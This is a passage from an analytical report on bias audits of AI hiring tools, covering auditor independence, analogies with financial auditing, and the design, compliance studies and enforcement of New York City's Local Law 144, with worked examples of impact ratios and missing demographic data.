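The city's law requires only the statistical analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other two groups of criteria because they doubt that anyone can judge the analysis without knowing how the company manages bias. That seems right, but all three groups mostly test how carefully a company has studied its tool. None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, so a company could apparently disclose a ratio of 0.5, document it well and pass. A regulator who knows the criteria would understand this, but an applicant who saw only the certificate would probably assume the tool was unbiased.

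### Testing the tool or checking the company's tests

An auditor can test a tool directly or check tests that the company has already run. Lam and colleagues allow both but base their procedure on checking, which costs less when a company has its own testing team and dozens or hundreds of algorithms. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too involved to judge them impartially, but concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping.

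The argument about distance is weaker. A second auditor could review the first one's tests, whereas a company running its own tests has the most to lose from a bad result. Evidence from other industries also suggests caution. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of factory monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, which found that PwC's audits had missed several major violations. The analyst partly blamed managers who had screened the information and interviews before the auditors saw them. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. An auditor of a hiring tool could reduce the risk by choosing which records to examine and submitting some test applications without warning.

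A second check also adds little if it fails in the same places as the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems, because two systems built on the same model probably share blind spots. Suppose the company's test misses a fault with probability p₁, the auditor's test misses it with probability p₂, and the correlation between the two misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

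p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two tests each miss 20% of faults independently, only 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12%. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, so the second test catches nothing that the first missed. Human auditors can also miss the same faults as the company if they reuse its dataset and its definition of a qualified applicant.

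### What bias auditing borrows from financial auditing

A financial auditor gathers enough appropriate evidence to give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. Lam and colleagues want bias auditors to work the same way.

To have enough evidence, an audit needs data on enough people, because a significance test on a small group often misses a real gap. When the evidence is too thin, financial auditors can issue a disclaimer instead of a clean, qualified or adverse opinion, explaining why they are giving no opinion. AI auditing has no widely adopted set of outcomes like this. A disclaimer would be more honest than a pass when a tool has assessed only a handful of disabled applicants.

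A misstatement is material if it could affect a reader's decision. In a bias audit, a small error can be material. Suppose a company reports that its tool recommended 500 of 1,000 men and 405 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.81. If the company wrongly counted ten of those women as recommended, the true ratio is 0.79, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The same error would matter much less if the ratio were 0.95. Whether an error is material therefore depends on who will use the result and for what, and bias auditors have no agreed rule for deciding it.

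Financial auditors also tell readers how much checking they did. Reasonable assurance means the auditor gathered enough evidence to say the accounts are fair. Limited assurance means a lighter review found no sign that they weren't. A bias auditor who reads documents without analysing data, as HireVue's did, should offer limited assurance at most.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more detailed scale of four levels for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The scale is for safety and security audits, but bias auditors could adopt the idea by saying whether they accepted the company's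 figures, recalculated them from its data or extracted the data themselves.

The analogy with financial audits is weaker on timing. Accounts cover a financial year that has already ended, whereas a developer can change a hiring tool the day after the audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that a sound audit can become inaccurate in this way, and that with language models the provider controls when this happens. An employer might not know that the model behind its screening tool had changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a hiring tool, the conditions might include the model version, the cut-off score and the types of job.

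Liability is also less developed for bias auditors than for financial auditors. Investors who relied on a negligent opinion can sometimes sue the financial auditor. It is unclear whether a rejected applicant, who has no contract with the bias auditor, could sue. Lam and colleagues warn that auditors may face liability for false assurance because they have no standard practices to follow. The lack of standards could also protect careless auditors, since a court would have no agreed level of care to hold them to.

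### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* ranks auditors' independence by who controls them. A company reviewing itself is the least independent, followed by another team in the same chain of command, then a separate organisation that the company pays. The most independent auditor is appointed and paid by someone other than the company and has enforceable rights of access. According to the paper, the audited companies pay for most of today's "third-party" audits of algorithms.

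The words "third-party" and "independent" can therefore mislead. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent even if the company pays for the audit, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Others disagree. When pymetrics advertised its audit as a third-party one, many researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors, as Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) report in *Who Audits the Auditors?*

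Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors too, and this arrangement has failed badly. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. Many people believe that Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of public companies.

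Raji and colleagues collected research on the same conflict of interest in other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the company they audited. Car owners who could choose their emissions inspector chose lenient ones and tended not to return to stations that failed their cars. Stations with more opportunities to sell owners other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before.

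The evidence is not entirely consistent. One study found that selling other services did not affect the quality of experts' reports on takeovers. Studies of forced rotation, in which auditors must periodically change clients, have mixed results, because a new auditor is less familiar with the client's staff but also knows less about its business. None of this research is about software, but a bias auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has much the same incentive as a car inspector.

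A company can also hire several auditors in confidence and publish only a favourable report. If each auditor has a 30% chance of wrongly passing a biased tool, and their mistakes are independent, a company that hires three has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one favourable report. Lam and colleagues say that little prevents auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible. An auditor who adopts stricter rules on independence than the law requires may lose customers.

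### Standards and the regress of mistrust

Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed accounting standards. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who wanted similar standards for AI but said that none was universally accepted. They disagreed about who should write them, and people from several organisations suggested their own organisation. One interviewee complained that a company could satisfy parts of a well-known management standard "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

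More detailed rules might help. Raji and colleagues cite a study in Belgium in which more rule-based auditing standards reduced errors and made auditors more independent. But they also cite research suggesting that very detailed standards encourage auditors to follow a checklist instead of using their judgment. The example of the candidates on the first page shows that the auditor of a hiring tool needs some discretion.

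Another criticism is that auditing shifts trust without creating any. If outsiders can't see how an auditor works, they have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Someone then has to audit the auditor, and someone else has to check that person's work. Lam and colleagues call this a "regress of mistrust," a phrase they borrow from the accounting scholar Michael Power. An official board that supervises auditors would need checking too.

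Lam and colleagues propose publishing an audit's criteria and results to make auditors' work easier to compare. But readers who see a criterion marked "met" must still trust the person who marked it. They can rely less on trust in auditors, and in whoever vets those auditors, if outsiders can check some of the evidence themselves, as researchers did with ProPublica's data on COMPAS. Few applicants would do such work, but they could benefit if a university, union or newspaper did.

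### The auditing profession

*Who Audits the Auditors?* reports the most detailed survey of algorithm auditors, which is now more than four years old. Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to audits. They received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Only 56 respondents had personally worked on an audit, and 90 of the 152 were in the United States. Africa, Asia and South America had one response each, so the results mostly describe American and European practice at the time.

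Just 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. More than three-quarters checked accuracy or fairness statistically, but only about half examined whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven provided some documentation and four provided results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients limited what they could share.

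Many respondents also lacked the power to get problems fixed. About 65% said that companies would not commit to a deadline for fixing problems, and 80% had recommended changes that a company never made. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted the law to require audits, but they ranked accrediting auditors among the least urgent of 13 possible reforms. The researchers nevertheless recommended a formal system for evaluating and possibly accrediting auditors.

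Newer evidence suggests that the AI assurance industry has grown faster than its standards. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, counted more than 524 companies in the UK market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, and described the quality of their services as "currently unclear". None of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

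*Going pro?* reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Its interviewees agreed that an audit team needs technical, legal and risk management skills, but described such different activities that the researchers found no coherent set of practices to call AI assurance. This evidence overlaps with the criterion audit's, because one interviewee was Shea Brown, BABL AI's chief executive and one of Lam's co-authors, according to the company's announcement, *BABL AI Recognized by Ada Lovelace Institute as a Key Voice* (Werner, 2025).

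The British government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It judged the market wasn't ready for the last two and decided to start by building a profession. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK announced the June launch of a consortium to do this, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. Its first tasks are to write a code of ethics and describe the skills auditors need. Both were still in progress a year after the government's roadmap, according to techUK's *One year on*. The code will be voluntary, so an auditor who broke it could presumably keep working.

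### Proposals for overseeing auditors

Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit schemes, in areas ranging from sweets to nursing homes. In six of the ten third-party schemes, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, who must be accredited. In the other four, a regulator chooses the auditor. Most of today's bias audits neither require accreditation nor have a regulator choose the auditor.

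They suggest that a regulator or accreditation body could assign auditors to companies, or that a central fund could pay them. An oversight board modelled on the PCAOB would set standards, discipline auditors, and decide whether companies must change auditors periodically and whether auditors may sell them other services. Auditors would file every report in a national registry, where the public or approved readers could see at least a summary. If companies had to register each audit before it began, they would find it much harder to hire three auditors and hide two of the reports.

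Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for the most advanced AI companies. This nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry.

Some evidence suggests that supervising auditors works. Research cited by Raji and colleagues found that PCAOB inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market. Training seems to help too. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. The evidence for compulsory state licences is weaker. Studies of accountants, dentists and teachers have mostly found little improvement in quality, and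 licensing reduces the number of people who can do the work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional organisation.

The evidence is stronger for changing who chooses and pays the auditor than for accreditation alone. An accredited auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. But a central fund to pay auditors would need money, and regulators would need enough staff to run it. The cost could be substantial for small software companies. Public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's reporting rules, according to one study. Regulators could begin with tools that assess large numbers of applicants and charge the tools' developers a fee in proportion to sales.

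The PCAOB also keeps some criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This encourages repairs, but bias auditing should not copy the rule without changes. If companies with biased hiring tools had the same privilege, applicants whom a tool had wrongly rejected might never learn about it, and they would need that information to seek redress.

### Audit-washing

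Some critics think audits can do more harm than good. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* says that a poor audit at best gives people no information and at worst helps excuse the harm it was meant to prevent. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) similarly describes audit-washing as lending credibility to a system that is "dysfunctional or otherwise inadequate".

Even a careful audit can make a company look responsible without resolving the complaints against it. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but this did not address complaints about how it had collected people's photographs. In 2020, outside auditors published an 89-page report highly critical of Facebook's record on civil rights. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals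 but not all of them, and nobody could compel it to adopt any. It could still cite the audit as evidence that it took the problem seriously.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that companies like audits and impact assessments because they can absorb the cost and carry on much as before. Governments may then focus on auditing instead of stricter rules, such as bans on particular uses. The institute notes that a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that industry supported voluntary frameworks. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) adds that accounting firms, standards bodies and investors are already shaping how auditing develops.

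Defenders reply that these are mostly objections to bad audits. The German Marshall Fund believes that clear standards, qualified auditors and proper access to data would make audits useful for enforcing the law. Outsiders have also used audits to expose companies that were breaking their promises. Raji and colleagues point out that repeated audits revealed continuing discrimination in Facebook's job and housing advertisements after the company had said it would stop.

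The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. AI Now credits independent investigations such as ProPublica's with drawing attention to harm. It also contrasts vague, general audits with regulators' inspections, which test whether a company has broken a specific rule. Its criticism is strongest against audits that a company commissions for itself, with no set standard to meet and no duty to act on the findings. It is less persuasive against auditing in general, because a regulator that banned discriminatory hiring tools would still need someone to find out which tools discriminated.

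It is harder to establish whether audits displace stricter rules, because a legislature that passes an audit law might otherwise have passed nothing. The risk would be smaller if the law also specified what must happen after a bad result. Regulators could also treat it as deceptive advertising when a company calls its tool "audited" without publishing the auditor's opinion.

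## What New York City's bias audit law produced

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial software. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain tools to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law has no rule for what must happen after a bad result. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, and researchers have since studied how many employers published audits, what the auditors experienced and what the audits contain.

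### Which tools need an audit

A tool needs an audit only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined this narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's.

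Two employers can therefore use the same software on the same applicants and have different obligations. An employer that bases 50% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 20% on experience needs an audit. One that gives the score and the interview 40% each doesn't, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't see how the employer weighs the score.

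The rule also exempts formulas that people write by hand, because it covers only software for which a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. An employer that programs its software to subtract points for career breaks may not need an audit, but it would need one if the software had learned the same penalty from data. The law also doesn't cover software that looks for people to contact, such as the Jobindex system in Denmark, because those people haven't applied for a job. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains that the law generally covers jobs done at least part-time at an office in the city, and remote jobs associated with an office there.

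### What the law requires

The employer must make sure the tool is audited. The developer has no such duty but may commission an audit for its customers to use. DCWP doesn't approve auditors. An auditor is disqualified if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or developer, or has a financial interest in either. The employer or developer can still choose and pay the auditor.

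If a tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for 23 groups: two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two. The law requires no figures on age or disability, so an audit might have revealed nothing about Mobley's age and disability claims.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the groups' "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

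The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, and explain the exclusion. This avoids some unreliable ratios, but a percentage is a poor test of reliability. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough for a reasonably precise ratio. With a small dataset, the auditor must report ratios for groups that are far too small to give reliable ones. One of DCWP's two sample audits covers only 168 people, so even groups of four exceed 2%. It gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33 based on 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. In the other sample, the only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and the auditor could have left that ratio out.

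Auditors must normally use records of how the tool treated real applicants. Several employers may pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Auditors can use test data if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP hasn't defined that phrase or set any standard for test data. The audit summary only has to explain how the auditor obtained the test data and why real records were inadequate.

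DCWP also forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex. US regulators made such inferences from surnames and addresses in car lending. The ban avoids the errors of inferred data, but it leaves auditors unable to classify applicants who don't disclose their race or sex. It may also discourage employers from collecting demographic data. Those that don't collect it may end up using test data, which can't show how they treated actual applicants.

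Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using such a tool, with instructions for requesting a different selection process. Employers may refuse the request. They can give notice through a single post on the careers page of their website, without mentioning any particular job.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and continue to use the tool, which suggests that the law is too lenient. One comment on the draft rule, in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected instead that an audit consisting only of impact ratios treats every difference between groups as bias. Both criticisms are fair, because the audit doesn't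 have to examine why a gap exists and so can't distinguish an employer that has a good explanation from one that has none.

### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as long as the researchers thought a dedicated applicant might spend.

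| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both an audit and a notice, but this doesn't show that most of the others broke the law. An employer might use no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might send notices by email. It might also have an audit that it has kept from the public. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Because of this, they couldn't count the employers that broke the law.

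Consumer Reports wrote to employers on the researchers' behalf and received 26 replies. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also drew it from a list that included some employers because they were already known to have published audits. The 5% rate may therefore be too high for similar employers in general.

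The students found the search frustrating. They clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were. Some employers listed the audit in a website footer or among privacy notices. One argued, in a long disclaimer published with its audit, that the law didn't cover its tool. After removing copies, the researchers had 13 reports, and they thought none explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

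Those reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. This could reflect fair tools or selective publication. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the threshold. Several auditors had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why.

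An employer's lawyers might well advise it to keep a bad result private. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish one. An employer that withholds the result would pay a penalty only if the city found out. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit could cost much more.

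### What the auditors reported

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. It concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, for four main reasons.

The city relied on publicity to change employers' behaviour. Applicants were supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push developers to improve the tools. For this to work, an employer must decide that its tool needs an audit and publish the result. Applicants must then find the audit, understand it and be able to apply elsewhere. Cornell's trained students usually failed to find an audit.

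The rule's history partly supports the claim that industry lobbying also narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. DCWP revised the definition after comments on its first draft "to ensure greater focus", although it later broadened the part about machine learning. *Auditing Work* points out that the final version excludes even intentionally discriminatory weights if a person sets them by hand. Of the 46 comments on the second draft, seven came from developers and six from employment law firms. Civil society groups sent 13, but labour unions were poorly represented.

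Auditors also found it very hard to get data. The law places duties only on employers, but the developer often has the model and its training data, so an auditor hired by an employer may depend on a company that has no legal duty to help. The city probably couldn't have imposed duties on developers based elsewhere, because its powers cover employers within its jurisdiction.

The interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some of the audit firms also offered consulting, such as advice on improving a model, because the required report alone doesn't help a client reduce bias.

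The interviews are useful evidence of how the law worked in practice, but weaker evidence of how biased the tools were. The researchers invited 42 people, and not every known auditor took part. Auditors would also gain business from a broader law, and some of the researchers had commented on the draft rule. The auditors' statement that most tools may fall below 0.8 needs to be confirmed by actual results, including unpublished ones.

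### What the audits contained

The largest study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick and colleagues, who analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They counted the results for each tool and type of job as one audit, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city had no public list of audits. They found reports for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, although the law wouldn't cover all of that software.

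At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios instead, and found that nine of 386, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. Much of the gap between the two percentages could come from this difference in counting. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently and at random, an audit with all 23 ratios would have about a 42% chance of containing at least one.

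All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern, as might happen by chance in small groups.

#### Test data and repeated results

Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' records, 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the source in the other 9%. Some auditors had produced the scores with a random number generator instead of the tool, so their audits didn't test the tool at all. Such audits also tend to make a tool look fair. If every group's scores come from the same random distribution, about half of each group will score above the median, and with a large enough sample every impact ratio will be close to 1, however biased the tool is. In other audits, the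 test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

The researchers also found results that appeared more than once without explanation, which they call "silent duplicates". For example, reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with repeated results. The repetition may be legitimate, since employers that pool their data could publish some of the same figures. But someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the result, if any, describes JetBlue's own use of the tool.

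#### Missing information and favourable verdicts

Many reports lacked basic information. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, even though the law requires employers to publish it. In 62%, they couldn't tell what job the tool was for, which the law doesn't require employers to disclose. Just over half of the audits contained impact ratios above 1, which should be impossible under the rule because the most selected group is supposed to be the comparison group.

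Comparing one year with the next was also difficult. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024, although some employers may have stopped using the tools. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Several employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, so only people who had saved a copy still had the previous results.

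BABL AI, the company behind the criterion audit, declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues cite its audits of Eightfold's matching software as examples. They found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. It may have failed some whose owners then kept the report private, but an applicant who reads only the published audits will see nothing but passes.

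### How missing data changes an impact ratio

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some of the applicants the tool had assessed. In several, these applicants outnumbered the rest. The law requires employers to publish the number of such applicants but not to explain how the missing data might affect the results.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference those applicants could make. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* more applicants didn't state their group. The group's selection rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the tool had rejected every one of them. The group would then have *n* + *x* applicants but still only *s* selections. The rate would be highest if they all belonged to the group and the tool had selected every one, which would add *x* to the selections as well.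 The true rate is therefore between these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both limits by the highest group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio. For example, suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be women, 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the highest selection rate is 0.5:

| Assumption | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
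|---|---|---|
| Ignore the unknown applicants | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All 50 are women whom the tool rejected | 40/150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All 50 are women whom the tool selected | 90/150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |

The published ratio of 0.8 just meets the four-fifths rule, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At 1.2, women would have the highest selection rate, so under the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83.

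When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They acknowledged that the method's main assumption, that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, is unlikely to be true. If the unknown applicants were instead divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure would fall to 28%. But they thought this was unlikely too, based on earlier research into how employers collect demographic data. Both percentages show how many of the published ratios could conceal a result below the threshold, not how many tools are biased.

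The limits also aren't absolute, because they hold the highest group's selection rate constant. If some of the unknown applicants were men the tool had selected, the men's rate would rise and the women's ratio could fall slightly below 0.53.

Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's sex, because the tool's records show how many of the unknown applicants it selected. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50. Women's selection rate is lowest, at 40/130, if all 30 rejected applicants are women and none of the 20 selected are. It is highest, at 60/120, if only the 20 selected applicants are women. If the highest rate stays at 0.5, the impact ratio is now between 0.62 and 1. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to publish the selection rate for unknown applicants, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

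### The city's enforcement

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with questions about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

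People filed only two complaints in two years, according to a software company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The low number is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, since applicants often don't know that software assessed them.

DCWP also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. Its staff hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, so they have a commercial interest in how the city enforces the law.

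The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had published an audit. The review could therefore reveal bad audits but not employers that had ignored the law altogether, which may be the larger problem.

Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The Comptroller's reading seems more convincing, because the law lets the city's lawyers ask a court to order compliance and doesn't require a complaint first.

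DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. It also refused to commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

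### Changes in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making one of the department's early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. In a speech shortly before a City Council hearing on AI in October, Levine outlined a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

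New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those that automate hiring and promotion, affect employees.

These steps could improve enforcement, but they don't change what an audit must contain. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the original law and the 2023 rule. It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone under the law this year or revisited the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

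### Faults in the design, the audits and the enforcement

The law's most serious faults are in its design, because they would have limited what an audit could do for an applicant even if every auditor had been careful and DCWP had enforced every provision. Employers could still have avoided an audit by giving the score no more weight than the interview. Auditors would have compared scores at the median instead of at the employer's real cut-off. An employer could also have kept using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3.

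The auditors were responsible for other problems. DCWP allowed test data, but it didn't require anyone to invent scores at random. An auditor without usable data could have declined the work or stated publicly that there was too little evidence for an opinion. The law also didn't require auditors to announce that a tool had passed when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Clearer rules or ordinary professional caution would have prevented some of this.

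DCWP could have caught several of the faults by reading the reports. For example, an employer that doesn't publish the date it first used a tool has broken the rule, whatever the quality of its audit. Better enforcement could also reduce null compliance, because an inspector who interviews recruiters and watches them use the tool could often find out how much weight the employer gives to a score, which a student searching online can't.

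Stricter enforcement could also backfire if the city doesn't change the law. An employer that expects an inspection may publish its audit, or it may reduce the score's official weight until the law no longer applies. Recruiters who see the score first might still follow it, and the employer would then have no duty to audit a tool that influenced its decisions as much as before.

### What the law achieved

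The law did make new information public. Without it, federal regulators would usually learn a hiring tool's impact ratios only by pursuing a complaint, and other people only through a lawsuit or a leak. By the end of 2024, anyone could read the results of more than 100 audits, and Gerchick and colleagues had combined them into a public dataset. Requiring ratios for race and sex together was also worthwhile, because comparing men with women alone produced no ratios below the 0.8 threshold.

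Publishing the audits also helped researchers discover weaknesses in the law. Employers that use test data have to explain where it came from, which is probably how researchers learned about the random scores. The Comptroller's staff could recheck DCWP's work because the 32 companies' audits were public. The law also created a market for auditors, and other governments could draw on the experience those auditors gained. However, the auditors' early work suggests they need much clearer standards.

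Some employers may have changed their behaviour. The employer that stopped using its tools for New York jobs may have spared applicants from a biased system, but it may also have sent them to recruiters whose biases nobody measures, because the law doesn't require audits of human decisions.

It is much harder to establish whether the law reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think null compliance makes it impossible for researchers to know this, which also means that critics can't prove the law had no effect. An employer might have received a bad audit result and replaced the tool before anyone outside heard about it. To find out how often this happened, researchers would need the audits that employers paid for but never published.

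## What technical standards and other laws require of bias testing

New York City's law prescribes a calculation and leaves most other decisions to the employer, whereas most technical standards for AI describe how a company should manage or test a system but don't set a maximum level of bias. A technical standard is a set of practices that experts agree on and that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

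### Standards for organisations, tests and auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard for organisations, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. An outside certification body can check this and issue a certificate. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a sales page for the standard, promotes it as a way to demonstrate "responsibility, transparency, and trustworthiness". The certificate covers only the company's procedures, so a developer could hold one and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, provided it had assessed and handled that risk as its procedures required.

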